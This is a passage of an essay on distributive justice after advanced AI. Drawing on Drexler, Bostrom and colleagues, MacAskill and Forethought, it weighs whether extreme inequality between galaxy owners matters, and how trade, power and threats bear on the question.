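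That makes fighting a bad bet. Suppose A can get 1,000 units by agreement, or can fight and either win 1,800 or go back to one unit. On the logarithmic scale, A should fight only if its chance of winning is above 92%. Drexler concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others.

The calculation changes if benefit is linear in resources, so that the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first. Both parties would still gain enormously compared with today, since even B would have 200 units, 200 times what it started with. But B would lose four-fifths of the benefit of an equal split, and A should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 56%.

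Some divisions are hard to justify even on a logarithmic scale. Drexler asked for a reasonable division of the gains, and a 90/10 split is nearly equal compared with the one between Leila and Hugo, who are more than 24 points apart on Drexler's scale. Someone with $1,000 and someone with $100 billion are only 8 points apart. People who think that 8-point gap matters today can't use logarithms to dismiss Leila's complaint unless they also believe that the benefit of wealth almost stops rising at some level.

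### Whether resources buy longer lives

The critic of the epilogue thinks there may be no level of wealth beyond which having more stops mattering. People soon tire of extra floor space, but energy can also give them longer lives and more computing power to think with. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. The critic concludes that the owner of one galaxy would have to die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand, just because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived.

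Even Leila could live for about 650 trillion years on the sunlight her moon receives in one year, if she became a digital mind running on 20 watts and could store energy without loss. It isn't obvious that having more would make her better off. With a fixed memory she would forget nearly all of such a life, and if she kept enlarging her memory she might turn into somebody she wouldn't recognise. Extra years might therefore eventually be worth little to people who care about staying themselves.

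One weakness of that reply is that nobody can say when it begins to apply. Few people could name an age at which one more good year would no longer be worth having. If there is no such age, the critic is right that Leila loses something real, however much she already has.

The assumption that extra years never lose their value also changes which moral theories support Leila. If a unit of energy gives anyone the same number of equally good years, moving a galaxy from Hugo to Leila leaves the total unchanged, so a utilitarian has no reason to do it. People who accept the Priority View do, because they think the years matter more when they go to the person with fewer. Parfit noted that priority could go either to people who are worse off at the time or to people who are worse off over their whole lives. If Leila is as happy as Hugo on any given day, she has a claim only on the whole-life version.

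The critic also points out that people in rich countries no longer die of famine but still die of poverty, through homelessness or lack of medicine. Removing one cause of death leaves others, so the poorest people after the Singularity might still die of things that more resources would have prevented. This is plausible, but it supports a guaranteed minimum more directly than it supports equal shares, because a country can make sure that everyone gets medicine without giving everyone the same income.

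### Power, status and the scramble for position

Even if Leila doesn't care how long Hugo lives, she might still worry about what he could do to her. Drexler thinks people object to others' wealth mainly because its owners tend to use it at other people's expense. Growth doesn't remove this worry, since power depends on relative holdings. If A and B split their wealth 90/10 and each spends a tenth of their share on influencing the law, A outspends B by nine to one, whether they have two units in total or 2,000.

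An advantage of that size could slowly undo B's gains. If A rewrote the rules once a generation, and each change took a tenth of B's remaining holdings, B's 200 units would shrink to about one after 50 generations. One reader of the critic's post thinks large inequalities always grow like this, because rich people use their wealth to take more, often legally. The reader believes only a fairly equal society can stay equal.

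This is a serious argument, but it depends on the rich being able to change the rules. If Leila and Hugo lived under a nightwatchman that neither could buy or reprogram, her moon would be as safe as his galaxies. Drexler similarly hopes for security systems that can defend but not attack. Leila would also need protection from her own mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any person into almost any deal. If only Hugo had one, he could legally persuade her to give up her moon, and her consent would no longer show that the deal was fair.

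Growth can't settle disputes about status either, because one person can rise in rank only if somebody else falls. Drexler would keep the present order, with billionaires still on top and building starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. That should make his plan easier for today's rich to accept, but the people at the bottom might never get another chance to rise. Astral Codex Ten sets out an argument that nobody could overtake anyone after the Singularity, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return.

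Frankfurt discusses someone who doesn't mind inequality itself but feels disrespected by whoever gave them less. He treats disrespect as a separate wrong from inequality, and thinks people who confuse the two exaggerate how much equality matters. If Hugo has a thousand galaxies because the negotiators thought Leila's claim didn't count, they have insulted her, and making her rich doesn't take back the insult. If the two started with equal shares and she knowingly sold hers, she may envy him, but it is harder to say that anyone has treated her with contempt.

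The gap could also do harm before the galaxies are divided. If people received galaxies in proportion to their existing wealth, each $13,000 would secure one, since the world has $260 trillion of investable assets and about 20 billion galaxies are reachable. The critic expects this incentive to lead people to take reckless bets, cut corners and oppose any safety measure that might delay their payday, and already sees signs of this in jokes about escaping the permanent underclass.

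### What Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose

Bostrom and colleagues make three main proposals about who should get what, meant to appeal to people who disagree about how much equality matters. They don't say how equal the final shares should be.

Universal benefit would give a share of the gains to everyone exposed to the risk from AI, even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it. Her claim may be modest, though. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that measure, a 1% risk of death calls for about $130,000 in compensation, which is tiny compared with the value of a moon. The sum would be far larger if the people at risk stood to lose trillions of years of life.

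They also recommend what they call epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. A tiny fraction of a very large economy can satisfy many wants completely. Giving each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year would take about $300 trillion, more than the world produced. If the economy doubled about six times, the same payment would take only 5% of output. Whether a rich state gave anything at all would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

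The same reasoning applies to weakly held moral concerns. A government that cares a little about farm animals may allow factory farming while meat is expensive, but will ban it once the country is rich enough that nobody minds the cost. A government that doesn't care about the animals at all will never ban it, however rich the country becomes. When everyone is rich, the priority is therefore to make sure that everyone cares at least a little about others, which is easier than making everyone generous.

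Their remaining proposal, continuity, would keep institutions stable and prevent unnecessary upheaval in who is rich and who is poor. This is some reason to keep existing property titles, but also a reason not to let wealth become much more concentrated than it is now.

Bostrom and colleagues expect these proposals to attract people who don't yet know whether they will win or lose. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, so an early agreement could work like insurance. Leila's moon would satisfy universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity, so these proposals protect her from poverty without requiring Hugo to give up any galaxies. Only the concern about concentration bears on how much he has.

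### People whose wants have no ceiling

A tiny fraction of the universe could satisfy most of what people want today, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible. People with impartial aims like this one may care little about Leila's complaint, but they do care who owns the galaxies because of what the owners will do with them.

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a future that looks wonderful by present standards could still fall far short of the best one possible, which is a reason to take unequal shares seriously. He puts humanity's chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe above 80%, but expects the future that follows to be less than a tenth as good as it could be. On this view, if everyone had a moon but the owners of the galaxies wasted the galaxies, nearly everything worth having would be lost.

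A peaceful settlement may be possible because people want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that people with ordinary wants could turn the Milky Way into a society they like, while utilitarians settled all the other galaxies. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, since the Milky Way is a small part of what is within reach. A minority could reach such a deal by trading. Forethought compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait and can buy most of them with a small part of the world's wealth, because the other collectors would rather have the money.

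Trade of this kind could produce someone like Hugo from an equal start. Suppose ten billion people each receive two galaxies, and one in a thousand of them is impartial. If half of the others sell their galaxies to the impartial people, those ten million end up with about a thousand each. They might use their galaxies entirely for other people's benefit and live no longer than Leila does. The inequality would then be in control of resources, and the lifespan argument would not apply to it.

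The sellers might not get much in return. If everyone also began with an equal share of the Sun, each seller's share would rise by only 0.2% even if the buyers offered all of their sunlight. Someone who cared nothing about distant galaxies might gladly accept that trade and regret it later.

Cheaper trades could matter more. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that people who want to reduce suffering might do better by compromising with others than by competing to control everything. If Hugo didn't care whether his digital workers suffered, and preventing their suffering made them only slightly more expensive to run, a small payment to him could protect an enormous number of them. Enforcing such a contract between galaxies would require something like Forethought's nightwatchman.

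Trade helps much less when both sides want as many resources as possible. Two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with their own form of worship can't both succeed, and they have little to trade. Some groups might find a shared use for the same matter. If one values happiness and the other wisdom, for example, a society whose members are both very happy and very wise would please both. Forethought doubts that this would often work for groups with very specific aims.

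Growing richer may also give more people unlimited wants, and most of those wants may not be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies, or want more shrines to themselves than a rival has. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that vastly greater wealth won't make people much more generous. It guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as among people in general, so if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, 99% of the bidders for distant galaxies would still want them for other purposes.

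Today, many people would give up a claim to distant galaxies in return for health, safety and comfort. Once they have all three, their remaining wants may be unlimited, and it will be harder to persuade them to trade their claims away. People who hope that trade will settle these claims therefore have a reason to agree on terms early, despite the arguments for waiting.

People with impartial aims are also easy to blackmail. If Leila cares deeply about animals and Hugo doesn't, he can threaten to fill a planet with suffering animals unless she gives him her moon. Even if he never carries out the threat, she may lose everything she has. Forethought thinks that carrying out a few threats could cancel much of the good from trade, and isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system strong enough to prevent them.
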